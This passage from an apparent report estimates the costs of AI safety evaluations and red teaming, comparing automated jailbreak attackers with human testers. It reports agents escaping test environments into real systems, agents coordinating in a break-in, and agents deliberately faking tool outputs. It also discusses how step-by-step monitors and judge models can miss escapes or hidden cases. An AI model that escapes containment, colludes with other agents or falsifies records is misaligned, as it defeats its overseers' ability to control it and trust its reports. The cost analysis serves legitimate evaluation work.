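| 10 million | $2.00 | 17.5% | $11.40 |
| 50 million | $10.00 | 30% | $33.30 |

The cost per success is lowest with a budget of about 3 million tokens. AISI suggests that finding this point helps evaluators avoid overspending, but in this example an evaluator who stopped there would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach 30%. The point is more useful for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal, who can use that budget and keep trying. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs a much larger budget.

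A larger study by the institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the pattern holds outside hacking. The researchers gave six models budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without. They also reanalyzed earlier hacking tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

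| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result rests on only twelve tasks. On the medical benchmark, a budget 600 times larger barely improved results, but all ten models in the main hacking suite were still improving at 50 million tokens. A tester can therefore save a lot by first running a few tasks with a large budget. If results stop improving before the budget runs out, the remaining tasks can run with a smaller one.

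The tester also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that split the same token budget, counting the ten as a success if any one worked. On expert questions, splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On research mathematics, it raised the score by only three points, and the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts. An attack that can work in a few exchanges is probably more like the expert questions, whereas breaking into a network takes a long series of steps that each depend on the last.

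Longer tasks also need more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. AISI tested models on breaking into a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's input prices, a billion tokens cost $200 if all come from the cache and $8,000 if none do.

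A token budget that is too small can change the conclusion of a safety test. AISI estimates that a current frontier model given 2.5 million tokens can complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to tasks of about fourteen hours at the same success rate. A reported success rate is hard to interpret without the token budget, particularly if the rate is low.

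### The target's price and reasoning effort

A red team has to attack the model its client uses, even if cheaper ones are available. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 at four times the median price of comparable models, for both input and output. Testing it would therefore cost about four times as much as testing a typical rival with the same number of tokens, before any difference in caching discounts. The tester can save money by using cheaper models as the attacker and the judge, as long as they are good enough.

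List prices can mislead because models rarely use the same number of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 32% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks. Reasoning tokens and the number of turns explained most of the differences. The same model could also use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens from one run of a question to another, so even a careful estimate for a single attempt can be far off.

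Many models let the user set the reasoning effort, which controls how much of this intermediate text they write. Higher effort costs more but doesn't reliably improve results. In 21 of Kapoor and colleagues' 36 comparisons, it did not improve accuracy. Making more tool calls doesn't guarantee a better score either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. A red team should probably test the setting that customers will use, then repeat part of the test at the highest setting an attacker could select.

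Batch processing halves the token price on Anthropic's rate card for the 5.1 models. It suits thousands of separate prompts whose answers aren't needed immediately. In a conversation, each message depends on the last reply, so a 100-turn attack would require 100 batches run one after another.

Falling prices will help offset these costs. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023. Those savings apply to repeating the same work, but testers of new models keep raising their budgets and lengthening their tasks. An evaluator who moves from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt uses 20 times as many, which would cancel more than a year of price cuts at that rate.

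### Environments, grading and containment

Testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in. To test whether an email assistant falls for a prompt injection, someone has to build a mailbox, fill it with believable messages and supply fake accounts that the assistant can misuse without hurting anyone. Before Kapoor and colleagues built common software for the job, setting up even a finished public benchmark could take one person a week. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week comes to $6,000, the cost of 3,260 of their average rollouts.

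Faulty environments waste money too. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also had to discard the results from one customer-service scaffold after paying for the runs, because they discovered that it contained examples from the test itself. In a red-team exercise, a broken tool could make an agent look safe by preventing it from carrying out the attacker's instructions.

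Some test environments need expensive hardware as well as tokens. One benchmark described in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* has agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, using a graphics processor for 24 hours per competition. That makes 1,800 processor-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, excluding the cost of tokens.

Grading is cheap when software can check the result. In many hacking tests, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, which a program can confirm instantly. Judging what an agent has built is much harder. PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers and grades them on 8,316 criteria in total. According to the Hugging Face article, the agent's work costs $400 a paper and grading costs $66 with a small judge model. A stronger judge would cost about $830 a paper, more than twice the cost of the agent's work.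 If a human expert spent one minute on each criterion, grading a paper would take about seven hours and cost $1,040 at $150 an hour. OpenAI made a cheaper version that costs $10 a paper to grade, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the code works.

Triage also takes longer. A 100-turn transcript of 100,000 tokens contains roughly 75,000 words. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take five hours and cost $750, compared with $37.50 for the fifteen-minute check in the chatbot example. In practice, testers have another model search the transcripts and then read the passages it flags, as Kapoor and colleagues did with 1,634 of their transcripts. This costs far less, but the testers will miss whatever the model overlooked.

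Containment means keeping an agent, and anything it builds, inside the test. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of cybersecurity tests and into real systems, and Anthropic traced its own cases to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet. After these incidents, every test of hacking skills should include containment. This requires separate machines and networks, local copies of the online services the agent needs, and someone with the authority to stop a run.

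Few prices for this work are public, but as a rough estimate, an engineer who spends 60 hours building an isolated network and ten more trying to break out of it would cost $10,500 at $150 an hour. That is about three times the $3,550 in model calls for one model on AISI's 71 hacking tasks, and it doesn't include investigating an escape, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Testers can reuse the network for later models, which spreads the cost, but someone has to test it again after every change to the set-up.

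Monitoring the agent uses tokens as well as staff time. A monitoring model that reads a 100-turn run once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens, but by then the agent may already have escaped. To stop an escape, the monitor has to check each step before the agent takes it. If it rereads the whole history every time, it processes 5.05 million tokens, the same number as the agent. A monitor that reads only the latest step is much cheaper, but it could miss an escape spread over many harmless-looking steps.

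## What does a full safety evaluation of a frontier model cost?

When a developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's tests and their results. Capability tests measure what the model could do for someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how much work it can do on its own. Safeguard red teaming checks whether people can get past the model's refusals and filters. Behavioral audits check for deception, sabotage and other conduct that nobody asked for. Human baselines measure how well skilled people do on the same tasks, and trials with novices test whether the model helps beginners do something dangerous. Outsiders often review part of the work. System cards include little about cost, so anyone who wants a total has to estimate it from hours and headcounts.

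In capability testing, writing good tasks costs more than running the model on them. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt on its hacking tasks, 500 tasks with five attempts each would cost $25,000 to run. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had cost around $100,000. Within about a year, it was nearly too easy to test the best models.

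AI can't yet take over much of the work of designing evaluations. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

One of the clearest figures for safeguard red teaming comes from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which reports over 9,000 hours of work by more than 400 outside testers and experts. That is 45 times as many hours as the £40,000 chatbot job took. At $50 an hour, 9,000 hours would cost $450,000, and at $150 an hour, $1.35 million. The total covers several campaigns, on subjects from prompt injection to biological weapons, so it can't be used to work out the cost of any one campaign.

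Behavioral audits have no comparable public cost figure. Typically, one model plays the users and tools in many invented situations while another scores the target model's behavior. The tokens cost as much as those for a long multi-turn test, and people still have to read the worst transcripts.

Developers sometimes replace an expensive measurement with a cheap one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests of research ability that the tests could no longer rule out the next danger level in the company's safety policy. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. If each researcher spent two hours on the question, the survey cost $4,800 at $150 an hour. The METR employee points out in the essay that outsiders may understandably distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

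### Human baselines

A model's score on a task is more informative when evaluators know how long a specialist needs for it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is built on this idea. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed experts on RE-Bench (machine-learning research), HCAST (mostly software work) and 66 shorter tasks, then compared those times with the models' success rates.

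A curve of this kind describes the relationship:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the estimated time horizon will be too.

RE-Bench, published in 2024, used 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours. At $150 an hour, that is at most about $85,000. HCAST (2025) used 563 attempts averaging under three hours each, for a total of more than 1,500 hours, or at least $225,000 at the same rate.

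Timing people on longer tasks is much more expensive. Most of the tasks METR originally used to estimate time horizons took its human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026). By early 2026, Opus 4.6 could complete more than 80% of them. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours because the set had too few tasks the model couldn't do.

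The METR employee's essay estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new, harder tasks, at 32 hours per baseline, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million. That implies more than $310 an hour, twice the rate used in the chatbot example. The essay doesn't break down the total, but an evaluator needs highly skilled people who are free for most of a week, and some of them will be paid for a full attempt and still fail. The $1 million excludes the cost of writing the tasks.

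This cost is likely to keep rising. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. One human attempt at a 27-hour task costs $4,050 at $150 an hour. A year later, an attempt at a task as long as the new time horizon would take about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, and cost more than $40,000, even if tokens became cheaper.

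Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a task would take a person instead of paying someone to do it. Newsroom America describes METR's newest tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. How much accuracy this loses depends on what the evaluators want to know. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier method, which treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact. For some tasks that average came from only a few attempts, and for others no human had succeeded, so METR had used an estimate.

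Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around the models' time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up would presumably have needed longer than those who finish. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

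An evaluator who only wants to know how fast models are improving can therefore use fairly rough baselines, but a developer that has promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a 40-hour time horizon needs more accurate ones. Halving the random error takes four times as many attempts. For the 50-task set, that means eight attempts per task, 12,800 hours and over $4 million. The extra attempts wouldn't correct a systematic error. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to check.

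### Trials with novices

A human baseline measures how well people perform without the model's help. A novice trial, often called an uplift study, measures how much the model helps beginners. Researchers randomly split them into two groups, give one the model and the other only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare the results.

These trials need many participants when success is rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those with the internet alone completed the core sequence. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference.

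A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% takes about 55 people in each group, or 110 in total. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 431 in each group, or 862 in total. If each participant costs $5,000, including pay, supervision and laboratory time, the first trial would cost $550,000 and the second $4.3 million, though the model doubles the success rate in both. Researchers can reduce the cost by choosing easier tasks or giving credit for partial progress, but then they have to argue that the results are still informative about the real danger.

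These studies are also slow. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, one trial on biological weapons took months, which makes such studies a poor guide to decisions about the latest model. The biology trial has the same weakness, since it tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in 2026. A finding that an old model gave little help is weak evidence about its successors.

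### Outside review

Some outside reviews need very little staff time. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, describes two red-team exercises on the systems that companies use to monitor their internal AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system. For OpenAI's, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each spent three weeks. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, the labor would cost $18,000 for the Anthropic exercise and $36,000 for the OpenAI one. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which looks like good value, but these figures exclude tokens, management and the time of the companies' staff.

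METR's pilot assessment of risks inside AI companies was much wider. METR says the assessment covered four developers from February 16 to March 16, 2026. No price for it is public.

Tokens cost far more than staff in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a proposal dated October 14, 2026, METR said that six days of investigating had used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to a developer's models. METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would have used more than $10 million. These figures cover only credits, and they are for an incident investigation, not an ordinary evaluation before release. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

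The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. If they spent all $400,000 on analyzing them, that would be about $308 per transcript. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million uncached input tokens, $308 would buy 38.5 million tokens, enough to read a 100,000-token transcript 385 times. This is only a rough illustration, because the real transcripts may have been far longer and the investigators also ran experiments.

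Reading the transcripts once wouldn't have been enough. A model has to search the agents' reasoning to learn why they joined the attack, and search again with different instructions to learn whether they meant to deceive people. About 1,200 agents had been sharing work on a message board, so an action in one transcript often made sense only when read with messages from other agents. The record was also partly false. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a tool appear to return something it hadn't. Someone still had to look for these cases, though the ones the investigators saw were easy to spot.

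Reading by hand would have cost more. At five hours for each 100,000-token transcript, 1,300 of them would take 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person, and cost $975,000. But a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators relied on the same model that was responsible for some of the bad behavior to read transcripts, and argued that this method would fail if models were really conspiring. Having people read a random sample would partly address this problem. A 5% sample, or 65 transcripts, would take 325 hours and cost $48,750. It would catch a reader model that often misreported what it read, but could well miss one that hid a few serious cases.

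OpenAI's own investigation makes METR's estimate of $10 million less surprising. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of graphics-processor time and scanned over 7 billion logs, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Three infrastructure experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini considers about $7 million a safe estimate. OpenAI may have moved the processors from other research instead of spending extra money.

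An outsider would have paid much more for the same work. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI's margin on computing had reached 70%. If that means computing costs 30 cents for every dollar of sales, work that costs OpenAI $7 million would cost a customer about $23 million. Similarly, a developer with that margin could donate $10 million in credits at a cost of about $3 million, provided it had enough spare capacity to avoid turning away paying customers.

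### A rough total

The next table applies these figures to a hypothetical evaluation with 500 tasks, 50 of them new. The hours spent writing tasks, the details of the behavioral audit and the cost per novice are assumptions.

| Part | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new tasks | 50 tasks × 80 hours × $150 | $600,000 |
| Running capability tests | 500 tasks × 5 attempts × $10 | $25,000 |
| Human baselines | 100 attempts × 32 hours × $312.50 | $1,000,000 |
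| Safeguard red teaming | 9,000 hours × $150 | $1,350,000 |
| Behavioral audit | 2,000 conversations × $5, plus 200 hours × $150 | $40,000 |
| Novice trial | 110 people × $5,000 | $550,000 |
| Outside review | 240 hours × $150 | $36,000 |
| Total | | $3,601,000 |

Model calls are about 1% of the total, the same share as in the cheap version of the chatbot test, and nearly all the remaining spending is on people. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A trial designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would alone add almost $3.8 million, and reviewing transcripts as intensively as in the Hugging Face investigation would add hundreds of thousands of dollars in tokens.

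Evaluating the next model would cost less, about $2 million if the developer reuses the tasks and baselines and under $1.5 million if it also skips the novice trial. But if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, tasks that are well beyond today's models may be too easy within a year, and the evaluator would then have to pay the $1.6 million again for longer ones.

### Who pays?

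Developers pay for most of the work in their own system cards. Outside evaluators that want to stay independent have to find money elsewhere. METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 20 evaluations like the one in the table, but it also has to cover research, risk assessments and investigations, and donors may spread their commitments over several years. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had sought much less, about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

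METR gets most of its money from foundations and wealthy individuals. It also lists AISI among its supporters and gets a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. The office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. METR doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept free tokens.

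These gifts can be large. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had donated. The extra use didn't stand out because METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from large evaluations. METR also had no budget limiting its use of the free credits, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. A company that received a monthly invoice would probably have noticed the theft sooner.

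Security adds to an evaluator's costs. After the theft and a later series of attacks, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from an outside firm. Evaluators who handle unreleased models can hardly avoid such spending, because someone trying to steal a model may find it easier to break into a small nonprofit than into the model's developer.

AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, has a funding policy similar to METR's. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI also took no payment for its audit involving Google DeepMind. Credits are harder to misuse than cash because nobody can pay a salary with them, but they still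 create dependence. An evaluator that plans its work around free credits would have to cut back if a displeased developer stopped supplying them, even if it accepts no cash.

Governments are the other main source of funding. Britain launched the forerunner of AISI in 2023 with £100 million, more than METR's recent commitments, and has since paid outside firms such as Faculty for parts of the work. In 2025 the European Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million (a little over $10 million at about $1.15 to the euro) for technical help with AI safety, divided among several kinds of risk. The total is roughly what METR thinks one rigorous investigation would use in credits.

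### Too expensive for outsiders?

Most university groups can't afford a $3.6 million evaluation, and a $10 million investigation would use up about 14% of everything METR raised in those six months. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that calls METR and other independent organizations "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. According to the statement, they struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

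These sums are small compared with what developers spend. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including experiments and training runs. The $3.6 million evaluation is 0.07% of that, and the $10 million investigation is 0.2%. Developers have far more money now. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering in November 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), over a thousand times METR's $71 million.

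Both points can be true, because they concern different budgets. An evaluation costs so little compared with training that a developer can't plausibly claim it couldn't afford one. But an outside evaluator has no share in the developer's revenue and may pay more than three times as much for the same computing. The practical disagreement is about how developers can fund evaluators without influencing the results. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding. If OpenAI had contributed 0.1% of its 2024 spending on research computing, the pool would have received $5 million from it, enough for one full evaluation but only half of a rigorous investigation. An evaluator paid from the pool would at least not have to worry about losing any one client.

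More funding can't remove every obstacle to a safety evaluation. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for projects from the funder Coefficient Giving, warns that outside evaluators already have trouble getting access and that tighter security will make it harder. Some work also takes time however large the budget is. An evaluator that could find 100 specialists could hire them all at once to get through the 3,200 hours of human baselines sooner, but each would still need most of a week, and someone would have to write and check the tasks first. The METR employee's essay warns that a benchmark can become too easy before it is finished. The same donation therefore buys more if it arrives before the model is available, which favors standing budgets over grants for single evaluations.

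## When are automated attackers cheaper than human testers?

In the hypothetical full evaluation, safeguard red teaming took 9,000 hours and cost $1.35 million, more than any other part. Software can do some of that work. Most automated attackers run in a loop. A judge model assesses each reply, and the attacker model uses the verdict, and often the reasons for it, to revise the attack. The loop ends when an attack works or the budget runs out.

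The judge can easily cost more than the attacker and the target together. The most detailed figures come from *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), which describes a system built at Microsoft. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the program that produces the attacks. After each cycle of about five minutes, it read the judges' comments and kept its latest change only if the overall score had risen. One run used 36 cycles against four mid-range models, and the other used 150 cycles against two OpenAI models with stronger safeguards.

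| | Four mid-range targets | Two stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attacks | $0.70 | $2.57 |
| Target | $18.30 | $17.90 |
| Three judges | $22.01 | $54.04 |
| Comparing attacks for similarity | $0.06 | $0.28 |
| Total | $41.07 | $74.78 |
| Attempts | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 579 | 258 |
| Cost per success | $0.07 | $0.29 |

The two runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. Judging accounted for 54% of the cost in the first run and 72% in the second, because three judge models each read every attack and reply. If the three judges were similarly priced, using only one would have saved about $50. The split can differ on rented hardware, as in AgenticRed, where its three models used equal processor time.

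The $115.85 doesn't include wages or the cost of the coding agent, which read results and wrote code throughout both runs. Gautam and colleagues also estimated token counts from text length and used GPT-4o's price for two newer models that had no public price. Even so, each attempt cost 1.5 to 3 cents, close to the two cents in the chatbot example.

### Spreading the cost of discovery

Gautam and colleagues reduced each run to a set of 200 attacks, which a tester can replay against another model for $1 to $3. Finding the attacks is therefore a fixed cost. If that cost is F and each target adds m, testing n targets costs an average of F/n + m per target.

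The next table uses m = $2. The third column adds the cost of 80 hours of an engineer's time, at $150 an hour, to set up the system. The last column also includes the cost of having a person check 20 flagged replies for each target, at 15 minutes each. The setup and checking times are assumptions.

| Targets | Model calls only | With set-up | With set-up and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $118 | $12,118 | $12,868 |
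| 10 | $14 | $1,214 | $1,964 |
| 100 | $3 | $123 | $873 |

Reusing an automated attacker on more targets lowers the set-up cost per target but not the cost of checking its results. With a hundred or more targets, checking makes up most of the cost per target.

Old attacks also work less well on new targets. Against five models that the agent had not practiced on, the first set of attacks succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and the second in 36%. The first set's success rate ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2, where the second set reached only 8.5%. A low score from replayed attacks could mean either that the model is robust or that the attacks are out of date.

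Low attack success rates can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A tester who wants that kind of evidence has to pay to find new attacks for each target.

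Discovery also costs more when the target is strong. In AutoRISE's second run, only a few percent of attempts worked during most of the first 100 cycles, and a tester with half the budget would have concluded that the two models were very hard to break. For comparison, Gautam and colleagues used another automated method that adapts its attacks to each target. Two rounds of improvement on 100 prompts took about five hours per target. The method's inventors allowed up to 150 rounds, which would take about 375 hours per target at that rate.

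### What do judge errors cost?

A wrong verdict from the judge does more harm in an automated search than in a list of fixed prompts, because the search keeps whatever the judge rewards. If the judge wrongly labels a certain kind of harmless reply as dangerous, the attacker model will learn to elicit more replies of that kind. Nasr and colleagues warn that judge models can be exploited in this way, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

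Gautam and colleagues first used a published set of grading rules, which often counted a reply as harmful merely because it discussed a harmful topic. They compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 1,100 replies and wrote new rules based on whether the reply would help someone do wrong. The share of flags that were correct rose from 67% to 91%, but the share of harmful replies that the judges caught fell from 91% to 86%.

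A judge that does well on such a test can still produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. In the two larger sets of human labels, about half the replies were harmful. The published scores imply that the judges caught about 82% of those and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If 20 attempts in 1,000 succeed, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 16 of them and raise about 35 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The true share is probably lower, because plain refusals are easier to classify than the borderline replies in a test set, but it rises as targets improve and real failures become rarer.

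Judges also disagree. According to the agent's notes, one judge flagged 10% of replies from the two stronger targets, while another flagged 0.8%. AutoRISE counted an attack as successful when at least two of the three judges agreed, so one judge's strictness could decide whether a run looked productive. When a buyer compares two vendors' attack success rates, part of the difference may come from the judges each vendor uses.

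Checking all 837 successes from the two runs by hand would cost far more than finding them. At fifteen minutes each, it would take 209 hours and cost about $31,400 at $150 an hour, or 270 times the model bill. Checking a random sample of 100 would cost $3,750 and give a fair estimate of the judges' false-alarm rate, but leave most individual findings unconfirmed. To find out what the judges missed, someone would also have to read a sample of the replies they didn't flag.

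A confirmed jailbreak also may not work a second time. When Gautam and colleagues replayed the second set of attacks, individual prompts worked again about 29% of the time on one of the two practice targets and 43% on the other. The overall success rates hardly changed between repeats. The list is therefore good evidence of how often the model fails, but a developer who tries a single attack from it will usually not see a failure.

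### How do automated attackers compare with people?

The largest published comparison comes from Crucible, a free website where people try to break AI systems in set challenges. Its owner, Dreadnode, also sells automated red-teaming tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

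Those percentages are shares of user-challenge pairs, and a pair counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only about 2% of individual attempts worked. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user had also worked by hand. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pure automation. Mulla and colleagues still recommend combining the two methods. The lower success rate doesn't disprove their advice, because many users probably tried a second method only after the first had failed.

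People who solved a challenge by hand were often quicker, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues put the typical speed advantage at 5.2 times and say it appeared on certain challenges that reward creative reasoning. They also warn that the automated times come disproportionately from hard challenges, because a user who can solve a challenge in a few minutes has no reason to write a program for it.

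OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a much larger gap, using a model trained specifically to attack other models. OpenAI rebuilt a public prompt-injection contest internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI doesn't give the number of people, the attempts each side made or the hours they spent, so the report can't be used to determine which side was cheaper.

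Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got the opposite result a year earlier. They compared an automated search with participants in a public contest on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

| Comparison | What counts as a success | Automated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
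| Crucible | One user eventually solves one challenge | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-Red | A working attack in one scenario | 84% | 13% |
| 29 scenarios, everyone together | Any participant breaks the scenario | 69% | 100% |
| 29 scenarios, best individual | That participant breaks the scenario | 69% | 75% |

The last two rows come from the same contest. Three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them. The same results could therefore support a headline that either people or machines won.

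### Why the comparisons mislead

Nasr and colleagues devote an appendix to the difficulty of comparing people with software fairly. One problem is that human skill varies widely. An open contest attracts beginners as well as experts, and some participants submit the same thing repeatedly. Against one defense, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any of the six models tested, yet somebody eventually beat every challenge in the contest. The average over all submissions therefore understates what skilled people can do. Counting the best result from hundreds of people overstates what a typical participant can do, because if 500 people each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

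The search ran only once on each scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. Several independent runs per scenario would probably have raised its result above 69%. A fairer test would give both sides the same dollar budget and use the software's budget for as many runs as it covers.

Users who automate also differ from those who don't. On Crucible, they had to know how to program and were willing to spend time on a script, so they might have done better than average by hand too. Nearly all users worked by hand, and 41% of all users never solved anything.

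The gap between automated and manual success rates on Crucible is harder to interpret because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones eight. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, eight attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and 472 almost always. Real challenges vary too much in difficulty for that calculation to predict results, but it shows how much extra attempts alone could raise the success rate. The sorting rules also widen the gap, because they initially labeled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who typed three prompts and left counted as a manual failure.

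The claimed time savings need the same scrutiny. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say that an AI agent made and sold by Dreadnode cuts red teaming from weeks to hours. In the company's test, an operator described the goals in ordinary language, without writing code, and the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. No expert did the same job by hand for comparison. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choices with an expert's, and they say that a comprehensive assessment takes days.

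The reported success rate of 85% is probably too high. Of the 674 attacks, 401 ended in a full jailbreak and 20 in partial compliance, for a total of 421, or 62%. The 85% matches the tool's 573 "findings" divided by 674. Those findings exceed the 421 successes by 152, which is also the number of findings rated low-severity, so the tool appears to have counted 152 refusals as findings. The same model was both attacker and judge, so a blind spot in one role would probably affect the other.

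At fifteen minutes each, checking all 573 findings would take 143 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. A client could check only the serious ones, and the tool lets people correct its verdicts. The tool still saves time on the work it replaces, mainly writing code to assemble attacks and collect results, but it doesn't reduce weeks of human judgment to hours.

### Cost per success

In the Crucible data, users spent a median of about 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't. With a manual success rate of 47.6%, that averages about 33 minutes per challenge, or $82 at $150 an hour. Dividing by the success rate gives a rough cost of $172 per success.

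For automated testing, suppose a programmer earning the same wage needs four hours to write a script, and each challenge takes 472.5 attempts at two cents apiece. Crucible confirms solutions automatically, so neither method requires a paid judge.

| | Cost per challenge | Share solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $82 | 47.6% | $172 |
| Script used on one challenge | $609 | 69.5% | $877 |
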